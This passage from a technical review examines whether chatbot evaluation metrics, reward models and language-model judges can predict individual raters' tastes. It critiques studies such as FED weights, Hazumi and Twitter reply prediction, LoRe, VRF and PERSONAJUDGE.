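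Kameyama and Komatani then regressed each column's overall ratings on three of its sub-ratings:

| Column | Coherence | Depth | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The raters fall into three groups. A and B care most about whether they like the chatbot, E cares most about coherence, and C and D weigh the three qualities about equally. The formula's typical error is about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Always predicting A's average rating would give an error of 1.1 points for A, so the sub-ratings clearly improve the predictions.

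Kameyama and Komatani also give weights for GPT-4o (0.46, 0.23 and 0.33), but these aren't comparable with the others because they were probably calculated from standardised scores. With these weights, the formula could never predict more than about 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, even though GPT-4o's most common overall rating was 3.

### Are the differences between the columns real?

With 125 conversations, each weight has a standard error of roughly 0.12, assuming the sub-ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate at about 0.5. Across the five raters, the depth weights have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the likability weights 0.13. Five people with identical priorities would produce about as much variation by chance.

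Coherence is different. Its weights have a standard deviation of 0.19, mostly because of rater E's weight of 0.89, which is about three standard errors above the average of the other four. Even among the 15 weights in the table, one that extreme would be unusual by chance.

Applying shrinkage to these weights would give every column the same weight for depth and nearly the same weight for likability. It would also lower E's weight for coherence from 0.89 to about 0.77. Instead of three kinds of rater, there would be one column with extra weight on coherence and four that are hard to tell apart.

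A high weight for likability would be hard to interpret even if it were reliable. Someone who enjoyed a conversation will probably call the chatbot likable and give a high overall rating, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. A developer could therefore learn that A values likability without learning what makes a chatbot likable to A.

A more basic problem is that each column may not contain a single person's ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi report that five different workers saw each conversation, but not that the same five saw all of them. They recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people normally pick up tasks one at a time and stop when they like. Column A could therefore contain one person's rating of the first conversation and another person's rating of the second.

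If each column mixes ratings from different people, the weights aren't evidence that individuals have different priorities. Mixing would also lower the correlations between columns, because some people rate more harshly than others and this would add noise within each column. The correlation between two real people might then be higher than 0.34, and the universal ceiling for one person would be higher than 0.58. The correlation of 0.78 with the average doesn't depend on who is in which column.

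Column E's unusual weight could come from one person who did most of the ratings in that column, from the way the file orders workers, or from chance. Worker identifiers would show who gave the ratings in each column. Without them, a researcher could repeatedly shuffle the five workers' ratings among the columns for each conversation, keeping each worker's overall rating and sub-ratings together, and refit the weights after each shuffle. If the weights differed as much between the shuffled columns as between the original ones, there would be no reason to treat the original columns as individual raters.

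FED also shows how a dataset can appear to contain less disagreement than it does. Mehri and Eskenazi report an agreement of 0.83 on the overall rating, far above the 0.34 between columns, for two reasons. They compared each rating with an average instead of with another person's rating, and they removed outliers by dropping the rating furthest from the mean of the five if its distance was more than half a standard deviation. The furthest rating always meets this condition unless all five are the same, so the rule removes a rating every time people disagree, which is when research on taste most needs all the ratings.

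### Testing the weights on one conversation

Kameyama and Komatani illustrate their weights with a short conversation about laser tag. The chatbot explains that it is like paintball with lasers and asks whether the user knows what paintball is. The user replies that they have played it and found it somewhat exciting but very tiring. The chatbot agrees, then asks for the user's favourite colour.

Raters C and E have the same sub-ratings for this conversation, but C's overall rating is 3 and E's is 1. Kameyama and Komatani explain that E cares most about coherence, where the chatbot got a middling score, while C also gives the chatbot credit for depth and likability.

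This can be checked using the published weights. To avoid zeros, Kameyama and Komatani added 1 to every score before fitting, so the calculation adds 1 to each sub-rating and subtracts 1 from the result. The last column of the table replaces the rater's sub-scores with GPT-4o's, which were 1 for all three qualities.

| Column | Coherence, depth, likability | Actual overall rating | Predicted from own sub-ratings | Predicted from GPT-4o's sub-scores |
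|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.55 | 2.06 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3.65 | 2.10 |
| C | 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 3.12 | 2.10 |
| D | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.61 | 2.06 |
| E | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2.73 | 2.08 |

The weights do put E below C, but by only 0.39 points, about a fifth of the actual 2-point gap. A and D also have identical sub-ratings and differ by two points overall, and the weights predict a slightly higher rating for D.

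The two ratings of 1 are both more than 1.5 points below the prediction, over twice the formula's typical error. Perhaps the sudden question about colours ruined the conversation for D and E in a way the three sub-ratings don't capture, or they may just as well have been careless. We can't tell which from one conversation. Either way, the low ratings aren't explained by D and E weighing coherence, depth and likability differently.

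### How much can weights change a prediction?

The weights in each column add up to almost the same total, between 1.53 and 1.55, so when a conversation has the same score for all three qualities, everyone's prediction is nearly the same, however different their priorities. GPT-4o gave the laser tag conversation three equal sub-scores, and the personalised metric predicts about 2.1 for all five columns, although the actual ratings range from 1 to 4.

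Weights make a difference only when a conversation is good in one way and bad in another. B and E have the most different weights, and their predicted ratings can differ by at most 1.1 points. A gap that large requires a conversation that is completely incoherent but as deep and likable as possible, which must be rare.

If the automatic sub-scores correlate with each other at 0.5, the metrics for B and E would correlate at about 0.94. The actual ratings in the two columns correlate at 0.24, so nearly all the disagreement must come from something other than the weights, such as inconsistency or different opinions about which conversations are coherent, deep and likable.

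Weights can still be useful. Owen's negative weight for inquisitiveness would separate his predictions from Marta's much more, because inquisitiveness lowers his ratings and raises hers. Coherence, depth and likability are poor choices for finding such differences because almost everybody wants more of all three. Kameyama and Komatani took them from FineD-Eval, an earlier universal metric, whose developers had found them useful for predicting overall ratings. Inquisitiveness, which is also in the FED data, would have been more interesting to include.

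### Does a weighted metric predict people better?

Kameyama and Komatani then built the metric in a 2026 paper in the *Transactions of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated each person's weights by regression and applied them to sub-scores from a language model. In experiments with several raters, the resulting overall scores had a lower mean squared error than the language model's own overall scores.

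This result is encouraging, but a metric can achieve it without learning anyone's priorities. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's overall scores averaged 1.95 and column A's averaged 2.89. Adding 0.94 to every GPT-4o score would reduce the mean squared error for A by 0.88, a large improvement on a five-point scale. Regression makes this correction automatically whenever a language model's scores average lower than the person's.

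A fairer comparison would use the same formula with the group's weights and the rater's own average. If Owen's weights still predict his ratings of new dialogues better than the group's weights do, they reflect something about his taste. Another simple check is to swap weights between raters, since Owen's weights should predict his ratings better than Marta's weights do.

### What the weights leave out

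The method assumes, often wrongly, that people agree on how interesting or likable a dialogue is and differ only in how much they care about these qualities. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi give the example of football, which some people find interesting and others don't.

Suppose Marta loves football, Owen is bored by it, and both give interest a weight of 0.5. Their own interest sub-ratings would predict their different reactions to a chat about the World Cup. But if an automatic metric replaces those sub-ratings with one interest score for both of them, the formula predicts the same effect on both ratings and loses their disagreement.

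Likability and style have the same problem. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, outsiders' scores for stylistic similarity didn't match the users' own. A program that reproduced the outsiders' scores would give the formula the wrong input, and no weight could correct it for every user.

People may divide quality up differently. In *Multi-aspect Evaluation for Utterances in Chat Dialogues*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka analysed how evaluators' ratings of chatbots on various measures were related. For each evaluator, the measures formed four groups, of which two were common to all the evaluators, one was similar between them and one was personal. A fixed list of qualities would probably cover the common groups well and the personal one badly.

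*Classification of Properties in Human-like Dialogue Systems Using Generative AI* (2025) supports the same conclusion but is much weaker evidence. Thirteen people each had three spoken conversations with a system built on GPT-3.5, and the researchers examined which impressions of the system went with a good conversation for each person. Inspiration, a sense of security and collaboration mattered to most people, while distance, personality and seriousness mattered only to some. But with three conversations per person, two unrelated scores will rank the conversations in the same order one time in six. One of the three versions of the system also ignored what the user said, which probably lowered most of its scores together.

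One remedy is to have a model learn each rater's idea of interesting from their past ratings, which takes more data than fitting a few weights. Another, which needs less data, is to replace broad qualities with narrower ones that everyone would score the same way. A researcher can ask a program whether a dialogue is about sport rather than whether it is interesting, and whether the chatbot makes jokes or asks about the user's family rather than whether it is likable. Marta and Owen would then have the same sub-scores but different weights, which is the situation the formula was designed for.

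Narrow features need more weights, though, and so more ratings from each person. They also can't capture a preference that depends on the situation. Owen dislikes a question about the user's marriage in a conversation about cello lessons, but he might welcome it if the user wanted to talk about a divorce. A weighted sum gives the question the same penalty in both conversations unless somebody adds a separate feature for uninvited personal questions.

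## Training an evaluator that knows who is judging

A trained model takes the conversation itself as input, so in principle it can learn when Owen minds a personal question. To predict his rating rather than Marta's, it also needs some information about who is judging.

### Ways to identify the rater

The most direct way to tell an evaluator who is judging is to use a learned token. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. A researcher can invent a word that stands for a rater, Owen, and include it in the input whenever the model predicts one of his scores. Training then adjusts the word's vector to make those scores easier to predict. Some models take the vector directly instead of treating it as a word. Both methods need some of Owen's ratings before the vector is useful.

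Profile text avoids this problem. The researcher puts a short description of the rater before the conversation, so the model can make predictions for someone who has never rated anything. This helps only if the description includes something relevant to the person's taste.

Researchers can also train one model for all raters but give each rater a separate small final layer, which turns the model's representation of a dialogue into that person's score. This works better with five people who have scored 150 dialogues each than with 500 people who have scored six each. When each person has scored only a few dialogues, researchers can group similar raters and give each group its own token, final layer or model.

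### One training step

Suppose a model describes each dialogue by three features: a constant 1, and its inquisitiveness and usefulness relative to the average. Owen's vector has one number for each feature, and all three start at 0. His predicted rating is a score shared by all raters, plus the sum of his numbers, each multiplied by the matching feature.

The cello conversation has a shared score of 3.5 and features of 1, 2 and 1. Owen gave it a 2, so the prediction is 1.5 points too high. Training changes each of his numbers in the direction that reduces the squared error:

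new number = old number − 0.05 × 2 × (prediction − rating) × feature

The 0.05 is the learning rate, which controls the step size. The next dialogue has equally useful advice but no personal questions (features of 1, −1 and 1). The evaluator also predicts 3.5 for this dialogue, and Owen gives it a 5.

| | Constant (severity) | Inquisitiveness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
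| After the cello conversation | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| After the second dialogue | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |

The first step lowers all three numbers, because one rating can't show whether Owen is harsh, dislikes personal questions or dislikes useful advice. The second step leaves only the dislike of personal questions. Real ratings rarely separate the explanations this clearly.

In a real model, the vector may have hundreds of unnamed numbers, and each training step also adjusts the layers that all raters share. Severity is probably the easiest thing for the model to learn, because accounting for it improves the prediction for every dialogue, while a particular taste matters only for some.

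### Predicting enjoyment on Hazumi

Tsuta, Yoshinaga and colleagues tested learned tokens on Hazumi, the Japanese conversations with an animated character, in *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024). They used 60 dialogues with 5,301 exchanges and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the participant's score for each exchange from the text.

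The researchers trained the evaluator on either the participants' own scores or the outsiders' average. They also marked each participant's utterances with either a token specific to that person or a token shared by all participants.

| Scores used for training | Correlation without identity | Correlation with identity |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' average | 0.141 | 0.142 |
| Participant's own | 0.166 | 0.496 |

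Tsuta and colleagues conclude that predicting interlocutors' scores requires both the interlocutors' own scores and their identity. The increase to 0.496 is large, but it may have little to do with taste.

The correlation appears to pool all the participants, so the own-habit baseline would reach √0.25 = 0.5 if a quarter of the variance lay between people. The model also reads the text, and its squared correlation rose from 0.028 to 0.246, so differences between people's averages could explain the whole gain if they made up about 22% of the variance. That is quite plausible, but Tsuta and colleagues don't report the baseline for Hazumi.

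Splitting each conversation 8:1:1 into training, validation and test portions makes this worse, because the model trained on about 70 exchanges with a participant and was tested on about nine from the same conversation. Each participant had only one conversation, so the token identified the conversation as well as the person. Someone who enjoyed a chat about travel during the training portion probably still enjoyed it in the test portion, and the model could use this without learning anything that would apply to the person's next conversation.

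Tsuta and colleagues also call the outsiders' scores useless for predicting the participants' scores, which is too strong, because Komatani and colleagues had found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two within a conversation. Komatani's outsiders watched video, though, while BERT was given only the text, so the failure may lie in predicting enjoyment from text rather than in the outsiders' scores.

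### Predicting whether someone will reply

Interlocutors' scores are expensive to collect, so Tsuta and colleagues' second method uses replies, which people give without being asked. It estimates the probability that a person will reply to the latest message and uses that as the message's score.

They took two-person Japanese conversations from Twitter (now X) and chose 10,000 users with at least 30 conversations each. They labeled a message as a positive example if the user answered it and a negative example if it ended the conversation. The test conversations took place later than the training conversations.

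| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common outcome across all users | 0.564 |
| User's own most common outcome | 0.683 |
| Text only | 0.668 |
| Text and profile | 0.746 |
| Text and user token | 0.751 |
| Text, profile and user token | 0.751 |

This is better evidence than the Hazumi result, because the test conversations were new and the study included a baseline based on each user's own rating habits. That baseline beat the model given the text but not the user's identity, and the model with a user token beat both.

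Still, the model could reach 0.751 without learning anyone's taste. It could learn which messages usually end a conversation and how often each user replies, then combine the two. A fairer comparison would give the text-only model one adjustable offset per user, so any further gain from the token would have to come from how each user responds to particular messages.

The effect of training set size weakly supports the simpler explanation. Apart from a peak at around 400 training samples per user, accuracy changed little until users had more than 1,200. A few dozen samples are enough to learn how often someone replies, while learning their taste presumably takes more. The improvement above 1,200 samples may come from the evaluator starting to learn taste.

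The good result for profiles has a similar problem. The profiles averaged 75 characters, and the same users appeared in the training and test data. The model could therefore use a profile only to identify the user, regardless of the traits it described. A test on new users would show whether the descriptions themselves help.

### Why identity didn't help with machine-written replies

Tsuta and colleagues then had a graduate student and one of the researchers score replies from 0 to 100 by how likely they would be to answer them. For each conversation, the two annotators scored one reply from a person and seven from different dialogue systems. The table shows how well each metric's scores correlated with the annotators' scores. The last column is for a BERT-based metric that estimates whether one message plausibly follows another.

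| Replies | No identity | User token | Profile | Plausible next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, annotator 1 | 0.646 | 0.720 | 0.754 | 0.477 |
| Human, annotator 2 | 0.578 | 0.582 | 0.543 | −0.028 |
| Machine, annotator 1 | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.369 | 0.416 |
| Machine, annotator 2 | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.337 |

For machine-written replies, adding the annotator's identity lowered the correlation for both annotators. The researchers think the model handles clumsy or irrelevant replies badly because it was trained on real conversations. The last column supports this, since checking only whether a reply made sense worked best on machine-written replies. The dialogue systems included versions of GPT-2, whose replies often drifted away from the conversation.

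It may also matter that the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each annotator. Knowing how often a person replies does not help to predict which responses that person will score higher. If the token had mostly learned reply frequency on X, the large gain in accuracy there would disappear in these correlations, as it did. Annotator 1's gain on human replies suggests that the token learned something more. But an earlier Japanese report on the experiment, *雑談対話における会話継続予測に基づくユーザ適応的応答評価* (2023), gives 400 scored replies for that annotator and 192 for the other. One in eight was written by a human, which leaves only 50 and 24 human replies.

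The 2023 report also suggests that annotator 2 may respond differently to machines than to people. If so, a model trained on how someone treats their friends would poorly predict how they treat a chatbot. Today's chatbots seldom write nonsense, so the first problem should be smaller now, but better writing doesn't solve the second.

Even a perfect prediction of replies wouldn't be a good measure of quality. A pleasant "Good night!" ends a conversation, and an insult may get an immediate answer. Tsuta and colleagues reduced some of the noise by keeping only conversations in which every reply came within 30 minutes, but the last message still counted as a negative example even if the conversation had reached a natural end. With chatbots, a metric based on replies can score the worse response higher. The woman with the cello answered the questions about her husband, perhaps out of politeness,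 and she might close the app as soon as she had a practice plan she liked, in which case the questions would score higher than the plan.

### Grouping raters who have few ratings

Researchers have tried grouping raters in dialogue breakdown detection, the task of finding chatbot messages after which the user can't continue the conversation. In the DSTC6 competition task *Dialogue Breakdown Detection*, typically 30 people labelled each chatbot message as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither. Entrants had to predict the most suitable label and the share of raters who chose each label.

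Takayama, Nomoto and Arase (2019), in *Dialogue breakdown detection robust to variations in annotators and dialogue systems*, addressed the differences between raters. In a 2017 workshop paper on the same problem, they had grouped raters with similar tendencies and trained one detector per group. Kuwahara, Ohmura and Katsurada (2020), in *アノテータごとの判断傾向を推定する破綻検出器の検討*, say that method performed well. However, the competition scored predictions for the whole panel, so a good result there doesn't show that a group's detector accurately predicts each member's ratings.

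Kuwahara and colleagues instead gave every rater a separate output. Their BERT model estimates the probabilities of the three labels, then multiplies them by a table specific to that rater. The table contains the probability that the rater gives one label when the majority would give another. A lenient rater's table would often turn "breakdown" into "not a breakdown". The researchers used the tables only in training because they wanted predictions free of individual tendencies.

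Accuracy rose from 0.608 to 0.625 with one training setting and to 0.616 with another. But in the first setting, the tables barely changed from their starting values and didn't differ between raters, so learning about individuals can't explain the larger gain. The tables also can't represent taste, because they apply the same correction to every message. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that they can't capture a rater who misses breakdowns only when the chatbot uses young people's slang.

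Later work on breakdowns doesn't always distinguish between individual raters. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) merges "possible breakdown" with "breakdown" and uses the fraction of raters who chose either.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a general way to group raters. The method calculates how often each pair of raters gave the same label, turns this into a distance, and applies a standard clustering algorithm. Each group's labels then serve as training data for that group. If every rater has labelled every item, the method skips grouping and treats each rater separately.

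The agreement rate is the method's weak point. If two raters have only ten items in common, the rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so clustering will put many people in the wrong group. Agreement also depends on how strictly people rate, so clustering may separate strict raters from lenient ones instead of separating people with different tastes.

This seems to have happened in Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. They used 1,300 conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated their helper's messages from one to five stars. For their analysis, they put users in the "majority" if more than 60% of a user's ratings were 4 or 5, and in the "minority" otherwise. This definition divides people by how generously they rate, or by how well their conversation went,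 rather than by what they like.

Fu and colleagues then compared emotional responses, such as reassurance, with practical ones, such as suggestions:

| Group | Emotional responses rated 4 or 5 | Practical responses rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94% | 91% |
| Minority | 44% | 33% |

They conclude that the minority prefers emotional responses more strongly than the majority does. The gap is 11 points in the minority and only three in the majority, but the majority gives high ratings so often that there is little room for a gap. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The odds of a high rating are about 1.5 times as high for emotional responses in the majority and 1.6 times as high in the minority, so by this measure the groups have nearly the same preference and differ mainly in how severely they rate.

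Fu and colleagues group users during training instead of by the 60% rule. They start with two models, assign each user to the model that gives the user's dialogues a higher probability, train each model further on its assigned users, and repeat the assignment and training ten times. They report better predictions, particularly for underrepresented users. But the probability depends on a dialogue's wording as well as its ratings, so the groups may partly reflect what people talked about.

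### Reward models with a vector for each user

Most recent work on predicting individual judgements concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that developers can train it to write better ones. They usually learn from choices between two replies. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two replies' scores, the model assumes that the rater picks the first with this probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

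If two replies' scores differ by one point, the rater picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made more probable.

A personal reward model needs different scores for different users. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) both calculate these scores as weighted sums, as in the formula for Owen's ratings of whole dialogues, but nobody has to choose the qualities to weight. The model learns a handful of scoring functions that all users share, together with each user's weights. For a new user, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer of that user's choices than training a whole model.

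Severity doesn't affect choices between two replies, so knowing it can't make a personal reward model look better than a shared one.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retested LoRe alongside their own method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives the accuracy of each model's predictions for new users. Besides PRISM, there is a second dataset, which contains workers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

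| Data and who ran the test | Choices per new user | Shared model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 10 | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
| Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues | 50 | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Simulated users, Bose and colleagues | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | – |
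| Simulated users, Lee and colleagues | 9 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |

The two results for LoRe on PRISM are hard to reconcile. The shared models did about equally well, so one test wasn't much harder than the other, yet LoRe gained ten points in the first and nothing in the second. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model, but in their experiments with VRF, a model 13 times larger improved accuracy by less than a point. They also built their pairs from the highest- and lowest-scored replies, and Bose and colleagues may not have done the same. A gain of ten points from about four choices per person would be remarkable, and until someone reproduces it, it is safer to expect one or two points on PRISM.

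The simulated users make personalisation look easier than it is. Their choices come from a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, which is the structure that LoRe and VRF assume. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, while real people change their minds.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with data from 854 real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept questions that seemed open to personal preference and pairs of replies on which five language-model judges disagreed. Three earlier kinds of personal reward model predicted 54% to 61% of the users' choices correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The filter removes many pairs in which one reply is plainly better, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

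VRF treats a user's taste as uncertain. It turns each choice into an estimate of the user's vector with a margin of error, then combines the estimates, giving the more certain ones more influence. This serves a similar purpose to shrinking a rater's weights towards the group's. On PRISM, VRF beat the shared model by 1.7 points for old and new users together, which is more than the variation between training runs. But replacing its training objective with the standard one lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, leaving it below the shared model. Technical choices such as the training objective can therefore matter more than whether a model is personal.

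*One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains the starting weights so that a single training step can adapt them to a new user. It also calculates accuracy for each user before averaging, so that a few prolific raters don't dominate the result.

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, reduces the number of choices each new user must make by showing them the pairs of replies for which its predictions are most uncertain. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. However, to learn the shared functions, PReF needs many people's opinions on the same replies, which PRISM doesn't have. The researchers therefore used language models to simulate PRISM's users and supply the missing choices, so their good results on that dataset come partly from simulated people.

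PReF was also tested with 28 volunteers. Each first chose between two replies 15 times so that PReF could learn their preferences. They then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's usual reply and a version rewritten to suit them. The volunteers picked the rewritten version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but the rewriting may have made changes that nearly everyone likes. Showing each volunteer some replies rewritten for another volunteer would have tested that.

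## Giving a language-model judge a person's profile or past judgements

Developers can also personalise a language-model judge without training anything. They put information about Owen into the prompt with the new conversation, and ask the judge what he would think of the conversation. The information can be a profile of Owen, examples of his past judgements, or a scoring guide that a model has inferred from those judgements. This method takes minutes to set up and works with any capable model.

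### One question, three prompts

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tells a chatbot she never learned to swim and asks how to start. In reply A, the chatbot asks whether something frightened her as a child. In reply B, it recommends a beginners' class for adults and describes the first lesson. The judge has to predict which reply a rater named Owen would prefer.

A profile prompt describes him:

> Owen is 52 and married. He lives in Leeds and works as a surveyor. Which reply would he prefer, A or B?

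An example prompt shows how he has scored other conversations:

> Owen gave a 2 to a chatbot that asked a woman about her marriage when she wanted to take up the cello. He gave a 5 to a chatbot that offered equally useful advice and asked nothing personal. Which reply would he prefer, A or B?

For an inferred guide, a model first reads Owen's past scores and turns them into rules:

> Take off two points if the chatbot asks about feelings or family that the user has not mentioned. Otherwise, score the usefulness of the advice. Apply this to replies A and B.

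The judge will probably choose B with all three prompts, but the profile contains nothing about personal questions. The judge may choose B because of a stereotype that middle-aged men want practical advice, and it would then be wrong about a surveyor who shares Marta's taste.

The examples are real evidence, but they may not help with a new case, such as a user who wants to talk about a divorce. The guide avoids this problem by stating when the rule applies, but the model may have invented the reason. A dislike of all questions would explain Owen's two scores just as well.

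| Prompt | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A short questionnaire and no ratings | It contains too little, and stereotypes fill the gap |
| Examples | A few of the person's own ratings, preferably with reasons | The examples are unlike the new case |
| Inferred guide | Enough ratings to write rules and check them | The rules are invented, or true of everybody |

### What a short profile adds

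In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested profile prompts on several tasks. For PRISM, they gave GPT-4 nine facts about a user, such as age, religion and country of birth, and had it predict which of two replies the user had scored higher. They left out near-ties and refusals.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply a PRISM user preferred | 68.5% | 72.8% |
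| How a person answered a survey question | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Which of two essays about a news article a person wrote | 49.8% | 59.1% |

(The caption on these results names another model, Command R+, but the figures with a profile match those reported elsewhere for GPT-4.)

About four-fifths of the judge's advantage over guessing on PRISM came from the replies alone. GPT-4 did much better on a fourth task, matching Reddit posts to their writers (94.6%). But those posts revealed facts in the profile, so the task tested reading comprehension more than knowledge of preferences.

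Dong and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to profiles that contain too little relevant information, and a comparison with people supports this explanation. Three people read each profile and predicted the profiled person's answer to a survey question. Their majority vote was right in 63.3% of 300 cases, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

The researchers also had the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for high certainty. GPT-4 reported high certainty on only 120 of 991 PRISM pairs, but it got 90% of those right, compared with 70% of the rest. High certainty probably picked out pairs in which one reply was plainly better, rather than pairs where the profile helped. When the profile contained only the user's religion, which seldom reveals which chatbot reply someone prefers, GPT-4 still reported high certainty on 92 pairs and got about 88% of them right.

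For the survey questions, many of which concerned politics, certainty depended much more on the profile. When the profile gave only the person's religion, the number of high-certainty predictions fell from 480 to 10. A developer can use stated certainty to decide when to ask the rater instead, but high accuracy on the certain cases isn't evidence that the judge can predict individual taste. Stated certainty is also unreliable in some models. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on survey questions when it was highly certain.

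Newer judges have gained even less from demographic facts than these older ones. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, several kinds of user information on a sample of PRISM. Demographic facts raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 63.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Users' own instructions, such as to be kind and truthful, raised it to 64.2%. Combining those instructions with users' ratings of what mattered to them and a description inferred from their past choices raised it to 66.2%.

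### Demographic facts and stereotypes

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of short texts with those of real people from the demographic groups named in the prompt. For models trained to follow instructions, naming the group made almost no difference to agreement on average, but it moved the ratings further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women.

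The problem was worst for offensiveness, where the judges exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than the average rater, but naming the group raised the judges' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost the same as everyone else's (0.003 higher), but adding the word "woman" raised the judges' scores by 0.039. The predictions would be even worse for someone who differs from the rest of their group.

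Giving the judge more facts about a person doesn't reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of eight facts on five small open models. For judging toxic comments, four of the models did best with one to three facts, and none did best with all eight. For politeness, four did best with no facts at all. Adding race lowered one model's agreement with human ratings from a kappa of 0.35 to 0.25.

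The researchers conclude that prompts can contain too many facts, but part of the pattern comes from selecting the best-scoring sets. There are 92 ways to choose one to three facts out of eight and only one way to choose all eight, so the best small set would tend to score higher than the full set even if the facts were useless. Selection explains the politeness result less well, because there a single prompt with no facts beat every combination for most models.

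### Do past judgements predict taste better?

Past judgements were more informative than demographic facts in nearly every test. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a model to predict the ratings of people who were not in its training data. Past ratings generally helped most, and they significantly improved the predictions on all four large datasets. Descriptions of each person's values, which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from those ratings, came second and kept over 70% of the useful information. Demographic facts added little except on a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology were highly predictive. The researchers also tested PRISM, but had too few ratings for a firm comparison.

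Some of that information was probably about severity. On DICES, the dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the useful information. One group was highly tolerant of offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it, which is close to dividing raters into lenient and harsh. The PRISM groups seem to differ more in taste, with some people preferring simple answers and others nuanced, comprehensive ones.

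*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that demographic facts barely improved predictions for raters who were not in the training data.

The P-GenRM experiments compare several prompts directly on the harder selection from PRISM and Chatbot Arena that Ryan and colleagues built. Raters chose between two replies, which also keeps differences in how harshly they score from affecting the comparison. The last row shows results for a universal reward model that the researchers trained on choices from the same two sources.

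| What the judge received | PRISM, Llama 3.1 70B | PRISM, o3 | Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.0% | 56.3% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| Demographic facts | 54.2% | – | – | – |
| Past choices | 57.1% | – | 58.7% | – |
| One inferred description per user | 58.2% | 58.5% | 63.1% | 67.7% |
| Description and scoring guide for the new case | 61.6% | 63.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
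| No user information, but trained | 63.4% | – | 71.1% | – |

On PRISM, a judge given a person's past choices scored about three points higher than one given demographic facts, and a judge given guides scored higher still. The guides had an advantage because the prompt could also include preferences that users had stated outright.

The universal model, which had no information about the user, beat every Llama prompt. Only o3 with a guide matched it on PRISM. Part of the gain from a personalised prompt may therefore come from learning what people on these platforms generally like, which a judge could infer from anyone's past choices.

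A few examples may not improve a judge's predictions. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge the one, three or five past choices most similar to the new case. Compared with no user information, this improved accuracy by at most half a point on PRISM and lowered it on Chatbot Arena. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could predict which parts of personalised research reports users would like. Even when given the users' papers, their actions and six examples, the judges did no better than always giving the most common answer.

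A rater's past judgements may be more useful to a language-model judge when they come with the rater's reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave judges up to eight of a rater's past judgements and got the largest gains by adding the rater's spoken explanations.

### Past reviews of films and stories

*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) introduced PerSE, a model trained to use examples like these. It is trained once on many reviewers, and then needs only one to five of a new reviewer's past reviews in the prompt. The researchers tested it on IMDb users' film scores, replacing the plots with anonymised summaries because language models may have memorised reviews of well-known films.

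| Prediction from three past reviews | Correlation with the reviewer's score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.214 |
| Reviewer's average past score | 0.301 |
| GPT-4 | 0.315 |
| PerSE, 13 billion parameters | 0.345 |

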